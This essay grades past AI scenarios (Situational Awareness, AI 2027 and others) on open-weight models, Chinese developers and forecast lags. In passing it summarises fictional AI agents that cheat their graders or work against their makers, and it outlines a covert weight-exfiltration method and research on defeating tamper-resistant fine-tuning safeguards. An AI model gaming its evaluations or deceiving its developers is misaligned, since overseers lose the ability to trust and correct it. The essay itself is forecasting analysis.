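The two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* notes that Epoch AI also regards two changes DeepSeek made to its models' design as real innovations. One is multi-head latent attention, which reduces memory use. A language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. This store, called the key-value cache, takes up a lot of memory with long texts, and multi-head latent attention compresses it. DeepSeek reported that V2's cache needed 93.3% less memory than that of the company's earlier 67-billion-parameter model.

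The other change affects the mixture of experts. Suppose a layer has 16 sub-networks and the router picks 2 for each token, which gives 120 possible pairs. If the designers cut each sub-network into four and let the router pick 8 of the resulting 64, there are about 4.4 billion possible combinations for the same amount of computation. The model can then match its sub-networks to each token much more precisely. DeepSeek had published both changes by May 2024, so Aschenbrenner's picture of Chinese developers as imitators had only just become outdated when he published it.

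DeepSeek trained V3 with roughly a tenth of the computation that Meta had used for the largest Llama 3.1, and reported better results on most tests. That tenfold gain in efficiency is at the low end of what Aschenbrenner expected American secrets to provide. However, Meta had chosen a conventional design, so the comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek's methods were as good as OpenAI's private ones.

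OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had signs of DeepSeek using its models' output for training. The scorecard finds such allegations credible but argues that they do not support Aschenbrenner's position. A company can collect a competitor's answers through ordinary customer accounts and train on them without stealing weights or secret algorithms, so the guarded data centres he proposed would not stop it. Distillation requires a strong closed model to learn from, so it can explain how a developer stays a few months behind but not how it would take the lead.

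It is unknown whether China also stole secrets, because a successful theft might never come to light. The main case in Situational Awareness, a Google engineer accused of taking AI code, dates from 2022 and 2023, before the forecast. War on the Rocks (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considered Chinese industrial espionage a primary concern for leading labs, but his concern isn't evidence that anyone succeeded.

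The forecast about China is also hard to disprove. Aschenbrenner wrote that a few American laboratories would be far ahead unless their secrets leaked, so if Chinese models keep up, he can say that the secrets leaked. His statement in *From GPT-4 to AGI* that open source would have a much harder time competing has no such condition, so it is a fairer test.

*Situational Awareness* also seems to have been wrong about which shortage would trouble Chinese developers more. It predicted that they could get enough chips but would lack ideas. In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder complained about the ban on chip exports while his company was publishing new ideas of its own.

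### Did the gap widen?

Situational Awareness came out when the gap between open and closed models was unusually small. DeepSeek-V2 had just caught up with GPT-4, and in July 2024 the largest Llama 3.1 tied with the best closed model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By early 2026 the gap had widened to four months on average, or six by Epoch's stricter rule.

The change looks bigger in index points. The best closed score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 14 a year since. Multiplying each rate by a typical lag gives an estimate of the distance between closed and open models. This is arithmetic, not a measurement:

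- Slower pace, three-month lag: 8 × 3/12 = 2 points
- Faster pace, four-month lag: 14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points

The lag in months grows by a third, while the distance in points more than doubles. Even if the lag had stayed at three months, the distance would have risen from 2 points to 3.5, because closed models now improve more each month. Whether open models have fallen much further behind therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in months or points.

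Epoch's published gap for early 2026 is 8 points, so the estimate of 4.7 is rough. It is probably too low because the four-month lag comes from a lenient test. The stricter six-month lag gives 14 × 6/12 = 7 points, which is close to the published gap.

The estimate for the earlier period is much less accurate. In July 2023 the largest Llama 2, at 113 points, was about 13 points behind GPT-4, rather than the estimated 2. The estimate assumes a steady yearly rate, so it misses sudden jumps like GPT-4. The gap was about 13 points in mid-2023, close to zero in the summer of 2024 and 8 points in early 2026. It widened after the essay appeared, but was still smaller than it had been a year before the essay.

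The result is clearest in effective compute, the unit Aschenbrenner used. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as he estimated, a four-month lag is a difference of 10^(4/12) ≈ 2.2 times, and a seven-month lag is 10^(7/12) ≈ 3.8 times. Both are far below the 10 to 100 times he expected from secret algorithms. He also estimated that American export controls made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories. The controls alone could therefore account for most of the gap, although this comparison assumes his 2024 growth rate is still about right.

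### Is it too early to judge?

In the two-year scorecard, posted in June 2026, a forum user called Edison judged the forecast about open source to be the essay's one clear miss. Edison considers the miss serious because Aschenbrenner's plan for keeping America ahead assumes that whoever secures the algorithms and weights keeps the advantage. Edison expected readers to dispute this verdict more than any other, and a commenter under *How did Leo do* did call it the most contested. Other readers made points on both sides. Edison also discloses that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the scorecard's text, so the reasons deserve more weight than the grade.

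Aschenbrenner's best defence is that he was mainly concerned with models near AGI. He called his series the single most likely scenario for the rest of the decade and warned that the error bars were very large. He forecast a two-year lag and a field of two or three leaders for the last years before superintelligence, which he expected by 2030. A company whose model can automate AI research might also keep it for its own use, and public comparisons would then understate the gap.

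Some developments since the spring of 2026 support the prediction in Situational Awareness that open models would fall behind. Meta and Alibaba both withheld their strongest models. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model trailed the best closed one by 6 points in April and 18 in December, although changes to the tests explain part of the increase.

This defence works for the claims tied to AGI but not for the one about "the next couple years", a period that ended in mid-2026. R1 also weakens the reasoning behind the forecast. If competitors can reproduce an important secret within months, secrecy alone is unlikely to produce a two-year gap. A gap that size could still come from a chip shortage, the cost of training, or companies withholding their weights. Aschenbrenner may turn out to be right about the gap but mostly wrong about its cause, though he did mention cost.

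R1 also weakens Aschenbrenner's case for strict security as a way to stay ahead. He accepted that it might slow American research by 10%, but argued that a lead built more slowly was better than losing everything to theft. This assumes that a lab keeps its lead if nobody steals from it. He wanted a lead of about two years, to leave time for safety work, and thought that two months would leave none. A lead of four to seven months is much closer to two months than to two years, and Chinese developers may have narrowed it that far without stealing anything. Strict security would still help protect the weights of a model that could automate AI research, the theft he feared most.

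People still disagree about secrecy. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues, much as Aschenbrenner did, that democracies are ahead and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese government to catch up. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (2025), a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes China's momentum partly to its open-weight models and to how quickly knowledge spreads among its companies. If the letter is right, American laboratories that stop publishing also lose some of the speed they gain by learning from one another.

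## What did AI 2027 say about open weights, and has it happened?

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his four co-authors expected at least one open model to keep up, ten months after Aschenbrenner predicted that open models would fall far behind. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose newest public model in late 2025 is Agent-0. By early 2026 several rival public models, "including an open-weights model", match or beat Agent-0. OpenBrain then releases a better model, Agent-1, and no open-weight model appears in the story again.

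### Where the text mentions openness

Andrew Dickson's essay on the omission of open models incorrectly states that the scenario never mentions them. The scenario's sentence about an open-weights model is the same in the version dated 3 April 2025, in the copy that AI Futures Project posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and on the current website. Some other passages have been rewritten since publication. *AI 2027* also links the term to the Open Source Initiative's page on open weights.

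Dickson does report a remark about activists and open source, from October 2027 in the slowdown ending, one of the story's two endings. By then a whistleblower has revealed that OpenBrain's Agent-4 may be working against its makers, and a committee of company and government representatives has voted 6–4 to slow down. The public can't agree on what it wants, and "activists talk about UBI [universal basic income] and open source". AI 2027 doesn't explain what the activists would like OpenBrain to publish, and the other ending has no such remark. A search for "open source" would find this remark but miss the earlier one, which uses "open-weights", and that may be why Dickson overlooked it.

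His wider complaint, that open models play no part in the plot, is nearly right. The open model of early 2026 affects the plot only by helping to push OpenBrain into releasing Agent-1. There was a precedent for this in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that his company would bring some releases forward.

AI 2027 also cites three open-weight models without mentioning that anyone could download them. In its footnotes, it uses DeepSeek's R1 to estimate how far China trails the United States, and cites both R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 for a method of filtering training data. In the slowdown ending, it gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of clever research making up for a lack of computing power.

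The story's claims about openness and China score as follows:

| Claim | Type | Period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches Agent-0 | Stated | Early 2026 | Happened |
| The leading public model took 10²⁷ operations to train | Stated | Late 2025 | Cannot yet be judged |
| Other companies are 3–9 months behind the leader | Stated | Late 2025 | Did not happen |
| The leading company keeps its best weights private | Implied | From late 2025 | Happened |
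| The best Chinese company is about six months behind | Stated | Mid-2026 | Happened |
| China begins to nationalise AI research | Stated | Mid-2026 | Did not happen |
| Chinese companies can't already get one another's weights | Implied | Mid-2026 | Did not happen |
| The leading company releases a cheap model that is easy to fine-tune | Stated | Late 2026 | Cannot yet be judged |
| China steals the leading company's weights | Stated | February 2027 | Cannot yet be judged |
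| Activists talk about open source | Stated | October 2027 | Cannot yet be judged |
| Chinese companies publish the strongest open weights | Silence | – | Not scored |

### Could an open model do what Agent-0 could?

Agent-0 is fictional, so the comparison needs a real model in its place. AI 2027 mentions an eight-month interval in a footnote about release dates. If that is the time between Agent-0 and Agent-1, OpenBrain released Agent-0 around mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so it is a reasonable substitute.

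By 20 April 2026, an open model had passed GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 that day, and it has 152 points to GPT-5's 150. AI 2027 divides 2026 into early, middle and late parts, so its "early 2026" probably lasts until about the end of April and includes this release.

A harder test is to compare K2.6 with the best closed model at the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November and scored 154. K2.6 scored two points lower, but Epoch's scores are too uncertain for that difference to show which model is better.

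Epoch's average lags for early 2026 give much the same answer. Under the lenient rule, the lag is four months, which would put the open models of late April level with the closed models of late December. Under the stricter rule, it is six months, which would put them level with the closed models of late October, when GPT-5 was out but Gemini 3 Pro was not. The claim therefore holds for GPT-5 under either rule, but for Gemini 3 Pro only under the lenient one.

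This was a good forecast, though only a sentence long. When AI 2027 came out, Epoch's latest estimate was that open models lagged by about a year, and Aschenbrenner expected a lag of a couple of years. With a one-year lag, no open model would have matched a mid-2025 Agent-0 until mid-2026. R1 had given some reason to expect a shorter lag, but AI 2027 gave no argument for its forecast, so it is hard to tell how much of its success was due to judgement.

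The claim could also come true while AI as a whole advanced more slowly than in the scenario. AI 2027 predicted that the coding agents of mid-2025 would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. According to AI Futures Project, the best score was 74.5% in mid-2025, from Claude Opus 4.1, and 81% at the end of the year. If Agent-0 has to be at least as good as the scenario's mid-2025 agents, no public model of 2025 qualifies, whether open or closed. Open and closed developers were both behind the scenario's schedule, so the gap between them was roughly what AI 2027 predicted.

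### Did an open model use as much computing power?

OpenBrain trains Agent-0 with 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, 50 times the authors' figure for GPT-4. No open model for which an estimate is available comes close. Outsiders can estimate the total for many open models, because their developers often publish both the size of the model and the amount of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

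Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. GLM-5, which Zhipu AI published in February 2026, uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, and Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2.85 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴

The table adds the same calculation for Kimi K2 and Epoch's estimate for the largest Llama 3.1.

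| Open-weight model | Published | Training operations | Agent-0 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 26 times as many |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | about 340 times as many |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | about 150 times as many |

The formula leaves out later training by trial and error, which developers rarely report in full. Even if that training doubled GLM-5's total compute, Agent-0 would still have used more than 70 times as much.

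The claim fails badly by this test, but this is the less suitable test. AI 2027 says that rival models match Agent-0 and then calls Agent-1 "more capable and reliable", so it is comparing what the models can do. It gives no training figure for the open model.

AI 2027's figure for the size of Agent-0's training run may also have been too high for any company. In February 2026, AI Futures Project judged its forecasts of computing power mostly accurate, but listed the size of the largest training run as a possible exception. Its best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. It could not rule out a larger run, because companies disclose so little about training.

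The size of the gap points the same way. Getting Agent-0's results from GLM-5's computation would take algorithms about 146 times as efficient. At Aschenbrenner's rate of improvement, 10^0.5 a year, that means

log₁₀(146) / 0.5 ≈ 4.3 years

of progress. Zhipu is very unlikely to have been four years ahead of OpenAI and Google in algorithms. The closed models of late 2025 probably took far fewer than 10²⁷ operations to train, so open developers had less to catch up with. Some of them may also have saved computation by training on closed models' answers.

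### How far ahead was the leading company?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it in late 2025, and this lead allows it to keep its newest systems for internal research. The real competition was much closer, with AI Futures Project putting the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

A single lag cannot describe the race if different companies lead in programming, mathematics and research. A reader who commented on the grading complained that the graders had not named the leader, and argued that no company was in front any more because each had concentrated on different skills.

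The three-to-nine-month range fits developers of open models much better. Epoch found that their average lag was 3.5 months up to October 2025. The trailing companies in AI 2027 are mostly OpenBrain's American competitors, which offer their own closed products, whereas the strongest developers that actually trailed by several months were mostly Chinese companies that published their weights.

On 11 January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a new scenario on its blog, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which changed this part of the story. OpenBrain now has two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, both only a month behind it at the start of 2027. Veld made this change because several companies were competing for the lead when he wrote the scenario, and he thought they might well continue to.

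### DeepCent's six months

AI 2027 invents a leading Chinese company, DeepCent, to avoid singling out a real one. A footnote names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies with strong projects. In mid-2026 of the story, DeepCent does impressive work with too few chips and is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models.

The measurements from that period fit this well. They put the best open models, which were Chinese, between about three and seven months behind.

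However, these figures count from a closed model's public release, whereas AI 2027 counts from when OpenBrain had the model. It uses R1 to explain the difference. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the full version of o1. AI 2027 argues that the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before it launched o1.

Nobody outside the companies knows how long they held their models back in 2026. The reader who disputed the idea of a single leader also speculated that customers received the best programming models about a month after the developers had them. Adding one or two months for this delay to the measured lags gives about four to nine months, so the forecast of six months was good.

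AI 2027 never shows DeepCent publishing its weights. DeepCent could be the unnamed developer of the open model in early 2026, since a company six months behind OpenBrain would match the mid-2025 Agent-0 around the start of 2026. But the text doesn't link DeepCent to that model.

Later passages suggest that DeepCent keeps its weights private. In June 2028, in the slowdown ending, American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that a new model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. They offer to prove this if China gives them access to the weights, but the Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. If DeepCent had published the weights, the diplomats would not need to ask for access.

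### Nationalisation

The biggest Chinese event in AI 2027's 2026 chapters is the General Secretary's decision, in the middle of that year, that China can no longer leave AI to competing companies. He orders them to start sharing information immediately, and over the next year the best researchers merge into a single group led by DeepCent. The government builds the group a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and the group can soon use almost half of China's AI computing power. More than 80% of new chips go to Tianwan.

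There is no public sign that this happened. Chinese companies kept competing through the second half of 2026, and the leader among open models changed repeatedly. Two of the companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, had gone public in Hong Kong in January, and Moonshot tightened its licence to protect its revenue. The government could have begun coordinating the companies secretly, but it could hardly have hidden a merger involving half the country's computing power.

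In AI 2027, the companies in the group at first share only ideas, because they are busy with work they have already started. By the end of 2026 they also share model weights and divide tasks among their data centres. Nationalisation would have achieved little by this if the companies had already been publishing their weights, so the plot implies that they had not. The passage could refer to unfinished or unreleased models, which would still be worth sharing. But for finished models the implication was wrong, because Moonshot, Zhipu, Xiaomi and DeepSeek all published weights that their rivals could download.

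The same companies shared ideas without a government order. Moonshot followed the general design of DeepSeek-V3 when it built Kimi K2, including the compressed memory that DeepSeek had introduced with V2. Zhipu used another DeepSeek technique in GLM-5 to reduce the computation needed for long texts. AI 2027 correctly predicted that Chinese developers would gain by pooling what they knew, but it expected that the state would have to force them to do it.

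AI 2027's forecast of nationalisation is also hard to reconcile with the open releases that actually followed. In the story, the Chinese government treats AI as a weapon in a contest with the United States, and DeepCent's researchers eventually move to a guarded site. A government with that view would probably forbid the company to release its best model openly, because the Pentagon could then use it too.

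### A model that customers can adapt

In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini in late 2026. The model costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is "more easily fine-tuned for different applications". Its success persuades many people that AI is the next big thing. This fine-tuning is the only example in the 2026 chapters of customers adapting a model.

AI 2027 doesn't say whether customers can download Agent-1-mini. It does say that OpenBrain "releases" Agent-1 while Chinese spies are planning to steal that model's weights, so a release in the scenario normally means access through the company's service. Fine-tuning through a service differs from the home methods that hobbyists use, because the customer sends examples to the company, which trains the model and keeps the result on its own computers.

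This claim can't be judged yet because late 2026 is not quite over. It is also unclear which company's model would count, since no single developer holds OpenBrain's position. Some real releases partly resemble Agent-1-mini. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, more than a year before the date in the story. Anyone can fine-tune it, but it was weaker than the best closed models at the time. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is small and derived from a much stronger model, but Meta was not the leading developer.

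By late 2026 many developers who wanted a cheap model to adapt were using open weights, above all Alibaba's Qwen. AI 2027 correctly predicted strong demand for cheap, adaptable models but had the leading closed company supplying them.

AI 2027 discusses fine-tuning again in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. An outside evaluator trains the model further on public information about biological weapons, and it becomes alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. OpenBrain had removed such information from the training data of Agent-3, the larger model from which it made Agent-3-mini, but AI 2027 says that putting it back is relatively simple. The American government fears that terrorists who obtained the weights might destroy civilisation. The public is protected because Agent-3-mini runs only on OpenBrain's servers, where it resists attempts to trick it into helping. AI 2027 therefore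 considers what people could do with a downloadable model of this strength, but in the scenario someone would have to steal it first.

### Theft and the other events of 2027

Chinese spies have been collecting OpenBrain's research secrets for years, and in February 2027 they steal the weights of Agent-2, which OpenBrain has decided not to release. In the version AI Futures Project originally posted, the spies use an insider's access to take about 100 gigabytes from each of 25 servers, or 2.5 terabytes in total, in less than two hours. Each server sends its part slowly enough to avoid a noticeable jump in network traffic.

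The theft requires OpenBrain to keep its best weights private. This has held up, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not published the weights of their leading models by late 2026. But in the story, valuable knowledge moves only from the United States to China, and nobody in America builds on a Chinese model, even though many Western developers were already building on Qwen and R1.

With the stolen model DeepCent reduces its lag from six months to two by August 2027. The two months contain far more progress, however. The authors express the speed of research as a multiplier, which compares OpenBrain's progress in algorithms with what it would achieve without AI's help:

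- In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5. If it stays there, a lag of six months is worth 6 × 1.5 = 9 months of ordinary progress.
- In June 2027 it is 10, and in August it is 25. A lag of two months is then worth between 2 × 10 = 20 and 2 × 25 = 50 months.

DeepCent is therefore closer to OpenBrain on the calendar and much further behind in what it knows how to do.

None of these events can be judged before their dates, and the authors no longer expect the scenario to happen on schedule. In a November 2025 note on the *AI 2027* website, they write that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The February 2026 grading put AI progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period between AI automating all programming and reaching superintelligence would end in mid-2029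 instead of 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI Futures Project moved the end to mid-2030.

### What the authors have said about openness since

The AI Futures Project published the grading on 12 February 2026. Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the chapters on mid-2025 and late 2025 almost sentence by sentence and did not discuss open-weight models. This was reasonable, because the sentence about the open model is in the early 2026 chapter, and that period had only just begun.

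They also said that during the rest of 2026 they would watch AI's effect on the speed of research, the revenue and value of the leading companies, the length of programming task that AI can complete, and harder benchmarks still to come. None of these measures separates open models from closed ones. In January, Lifland had invited readers to forecast AI progress in 2026, and the announcement named benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up of research and public opinion.

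The graders made these choices because they wanted to know how soon AI would begin to automate its own development, and they could learn little about that from a company's decision to publish its weights. They did correct the size of OpenBrain's lead, and Veld's new scenario includes a similar correction.

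## Did other scenarios of 2022 to 2025 give open models a larger part?

Some other scenarios gave open models a larger part than *AI 2027*, which gave them one sentence in its plot. In two stories, from December 2022 and the spring of 2023, amateurs and propagandists adapt models that anyone can download. In the five scenarios of *The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, open models change the course of events several times.

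*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* apparently gives open models no part. Andrew Dickson, in an essay criticising such omissions, writes that it never mentions open source or open models. He overlooked the relevant sentence in *AI 2027*, so he may have missed a mention here too.

### GPT-Hitler and the stolen drug model

In *The next decades might be wild* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn imagined daily life in a world where forecasts of transformative AI by about 2036 prove right. Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, drew inspiration from Kokotajlo's vignette and a workshop led by Tamay Besiroglu.

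In his account of the years up to 2030, the largest developers employ safety teams, while smaller competitors that want to be careful go out of business. Some companies and collectives then call for AI to be democratised and "irreversibly spread access" to powerful models that nobody has audited. Safety researchers object, but most people are too busy enjoying the new images, videos and music to listen.

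Stable Diffusion was four months old when Hobbhahn wrote this, so he was partly describing what was already happening. The practice then spread to language models. His phrase "without any auditing" is too strong for the main releases, since Meta and OpenAI test their models before publishing them, but it fits most derivative models, because there are too many for anyone to check.

Hobbhahn also tells the story of one derivative. A YouTuber who used to work on language models fine-tunes a publicly available one on Nazi texts and the captions of Hitler documentaries. He connects the result, GPT-Hitler, to a Twitter account and plans to make a video about it after a week. On the sixth night, while he sleeps, a prominent right-wing figure shares one of its antisemitic posts. By morning the bot has taken more than 10,000 actions, insulted over 1,000 people and incited violence. Its owner apologises,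 and a court sends him to prison for a couple of years.

Most of what Hobbhahn described had already happened. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on years of posts from 4chan's politics board, then let bots using the model post there thousands of times. Researchers criticised him and Hugging Face blocked downloads of the model, but he did not go to prison. The best-known later case involved a closed model, xAI's Grok, which praised Hitler on X in July 2025 after xAI changed its instructions. Hobbhahn was right that fine-tuning makes such a bot easy to build, but a company can also produce one by accident without fine-tuning.

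In the story's 2030s, weights become public through theft. A drug company refuses to publish its profitable model for designing medicines, so hackers who say they want to democratise AI steal the model and release it. Other people then use it to create a pathogen and spread it at Dubai airport. The pathogen kills about 1,000 people and dies out only because it kills its hosts faster than it can spread. A slightly different one might have killed up to two billion. Governments pass no major laws in response, and news coverage moves to other subjects within a week.

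Three months after Hobbhahn published this, somebody leaked LLaMA. That leak was much less dangerous, because LLaMA was a general language model of modest ability, but it showed that a company could lose control of weights it meant to restrict.

Writing year by year led Hobbhahn to a conclusion he says he had underestimated: people will fine-tune, update and modify AI systems in many different places, so a safe base model may have unsafe descendants, and "there might be millions of descendants". This describes the derivative models of 2026 better than anything in the longer scenarios by Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, though no single model family has reached a million derivatives yet on Hugging Face's count.

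Kokotajlo praised the story but disagreed with its pace. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *The next decades might be wild*, he wrote that Hobbhahn's 2020s were roughly what he would expect if progress towards general AI stopped and people could only do small fine-tuning runs on existing models. In practice, frontier progress and fine-tuning both continued, and each frontier advance gave people who fine-tune open models a better starting point a few months later.

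In April 2023 Hobbhahn wrote that many of the events he had put in the 2030s might come before 2030. But no Chinese company publishes its model weights in his story, and China appears mainly because of the conflict over Taiwan's chip factories.

### A story written two weeks after the LLaMA leak

*What 2025 looks like* is a shorter story by a member of the LessWrong development team, who wrote most of it in mid-March 2023 and posted it about six weeks later. It covers 2023 to 2025 and is among the first scenarios to mention LLaMA by name. The author aimed for a plausible story and did not claim it was the most likely one.

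LLaMA appears in the chapter on 2024, an American election year. OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to write propaganda, but anyone who wants a propaganda bot can use a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. Connecting a model to Twitter takes little skill, and GPT-4 will give instructions. Most people can no longer tell whether a person or a program wrote what they read, so they give up on online discussion. According to the scenario, GPT-3 was already good enough for a convincing Twitter bot, but far more people know this in 2024.

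The story was right about what people could do with open models. Uncensored versions of LLaMA appeared within weeks of the story, and the Russian network CopyCop later ran its own copies of Llama 3. The effect on the public was much smaller than in the story, and people kept arguing online throughout the 2024 campaign. Propagandists also relied less on open models than in the story. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, and that none had gained much of an audience by using them.

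In the same chapter, the Chinese government decides that AI is too important for companies to be afraid of making mistakes, so it gives developers a lot of money and assures them that they won't suffer much if a model departs from the party line. The real government kept its restrictions. Rules in effect since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek-R1 still followed the official position in January 2025. Chinese models spread abroad despite the censorship, partly because foreign users could download the weights and train the censorship away, as Perplexity did with R1. The story has no open Chinese models, so this workaround does not appear in it.

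In this scenario, people use OpenAI's GPT-6 for almost everything by 2025. OpenAI detects attempts to get around its safeguards and cuts off the users responsible, which it could not do if it had published the weights. Fine-tuned models help in accounting, medicine and construction, but the author doesn't say whether companies build them on open or closed models.

One reader made a more modest forecast in the comments. Developers were short of computing power and good data, so the reader expected "everyone catching up to GPT-4" over the next two years and gave a 65% chance that nobody would offer a much larger successor before 2025. Both predictions proved accurate, and DeepSeek and Meta had each caught up with GPT-4 by the summer of 2024.

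| Text | Claim | Type | Period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The next decades might be wild* | Companies and collectives spread powerful models without audits | Stated | Before 2030 | Happened |
| *The next decades might be wild* | A YouTuber turns a public model into GPT-Hitler and goes to prison | Stated | Before 2030 | Cannot yet be judged |
| *The next decades might be wild* | Hackers publish a drug company's model, and others make a pathogen with it | Stated | 2030s | Cannot yet be judged |
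| *What 2025 looks like* | Propagandists can use fine-tuned LLaMA in place of OpenAI's models | Stated | 2024 | Happened |
| *What 2025 looks like* | Most people give up on online discussion | Stated | 2024 | Did not happen |
| *What 2025 looks like* | China lets models depart from the party line | Stated | 2024 | Did not happen |
| *What 2025 looks like* | OpenAI keeps the weights of its best model private | Implied | 2025 | Happened |
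| Both | Chinese companies publish the strongest open weights | Silence | – | Not scored |

### How the Centre for Future Generations chose its five futures

The Centre wanted to help governments test their policies against several futures, so it did not try to predict a single one. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025), a paper dated 10 July that contains the Centre's stories, describes the method as a mixture of expert consultation and morphological analysis. In a morphological analysis, planners list the factors that could shape the future and give each a few possible values. Six factors with three values each, for example, produce 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The planners discard contradictory combinations and turn a handful of the rest into stories.

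The five stories differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the best systems is. Each splits into two endings. The Centre thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland from the *AI 2027* team among its advisers, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse the result.

Concentration and openness are different, though easy to confuse. If six companies develop models and all keep their weights private, development is less concentrated, but the public still can't download anything. In 2026 a few Chinese companies built nearly all the strongest open models, and anyone could download them. A chart that shows only concentration has no obvious place for this combination of few developers and public access.

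The Centre therefore did not vary openness directly. Openness comes up in the plot of each scenario, and "Big AI" also assumes from the start that developers keep their best systems closed because they fear lawsuits and face pressure from investors.

### Plateau

Open models play the largest part in the story "Plateau." Companies run short of good training data, and their agents learn to cheat the programs that grade them instead of mastering the tasks. American investment dries up while Europe increases its spending, and by the end of 2025 one European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders.

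In 2026, developers learn to compress strong models until they run on phones and laptops. Some firms publish their older or smaller models, and volunteers pool their computers to fine-tune them. Models for particular languages and communities flourish, especially in areas that large companies are reluctant to enter.

The European part did not come true. Mistral's best model of late 2025, the open-weight Mistral Large 3, was well behind the leaders. American investment did not dry up either. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before.

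The description of small models was much more accurate. Google, OpenAI and Meta all published models smaller than their best ones, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B became popular because people could run it at home. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, used Qwen for a 2025 version of its model for South-East Asian languages. Volunteers had begun to pool their computers before the Centre's paper came out. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model made by further training an Alibaba model on computers contributed from around the world.

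However, "Plateau" links the success of open models to a slowdown at the frontier, as Kokotajlo's comment on Hobbhahn did. In 2026, small open models did well even though the best closed models kept improving quickly. In the story, firms also mainly release models they no longer need, whereas Moonshot and DeepSeek published their largest models.

In the first ending, "A bright winter", open models keep prices low and AI becomes an ordinary tool. The second, "Decentralised mayhem", is the most detailed account of an open release going wrong in any of these texts:

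1. In mid-2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, builds an agent that works reliably for long periods. Rivals hire away its researchers and learn how it was done.
2. Four months later OmniAI, the leading American open-weight developer, matches it. OmniAI is worried about misuse, so it publishes the weights but keeps back the software that turns the model into an agent. It also trains the model to resist malicious fine-tuning.
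3. Volunteers soon write their own agent software. European governments refuse to restrict the model because their public services depend on open weights to keep sensitive data at home.
4. In December 2027 a research group breaks the protection against fine-tuning without making the model any less capable. Uncensored copies spread.
5. Criminals use them for ransomware attacks on shops, delivery networks and town governments. The agents aren't especially clever, but there are too many of them for poorly protected systems to handle.
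6. In 2028 the United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of models above a certain size. Small businesses have to buy protection from closed developers.

The fourth step is well grounded in research. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) proposed a defence of this kind. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) showed that small changes to the attack could defeat such defences.

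OmniAI's four-month delay equals the average lag Epoch AI measured for early 2026, but in reality the companies this close were Chinese. Two of them, Moonshot and MiniMax, began limiting their models' cyber abilities about a year before OmniAI becomes cautious. Moonshot's method of leaving out the relevant training data may work better than OmniAI's approach, because an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of unlocking what it already knows. *AI 2027* suggests that even teaching it something new may be fairly easy, since an evaluator there restores missing biological knowledge by fine-tuning.

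### The company that stopped publishing

The Centre's closest match with a real event is in "Big AI". Investors in OmniAI complain during 2025 that it is losing money by giving away its best models, but its leaders think openness will win over developers. In early 2026 OmniAI releases an agent that disappoints users. The company then gives in to the investors, sells access to its best models and publishes only smaller or older ones.

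Meta did much the same in April 2026, when it followed the disappointing Llama 4 with a closed model, Muse Spark. In 2025, Dickson had called organisations like Meta "extremely ideologically committed" to open release, while the Centre had given more thought to what investors would want.

The forecast deserves less credit for two reasons. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that leaders of Meta's new AI laboratory were discussing a move to closed models, so the idea was no longer surprising by that summer. OmniAI's reversal also appears only in the web version of "Big AI". Özcan and colleagues tell the scenario differently in the dated paper, without the reversal. The reversal therefore counts as a forecast only if the Centre wrote the web version before Meta changed course.

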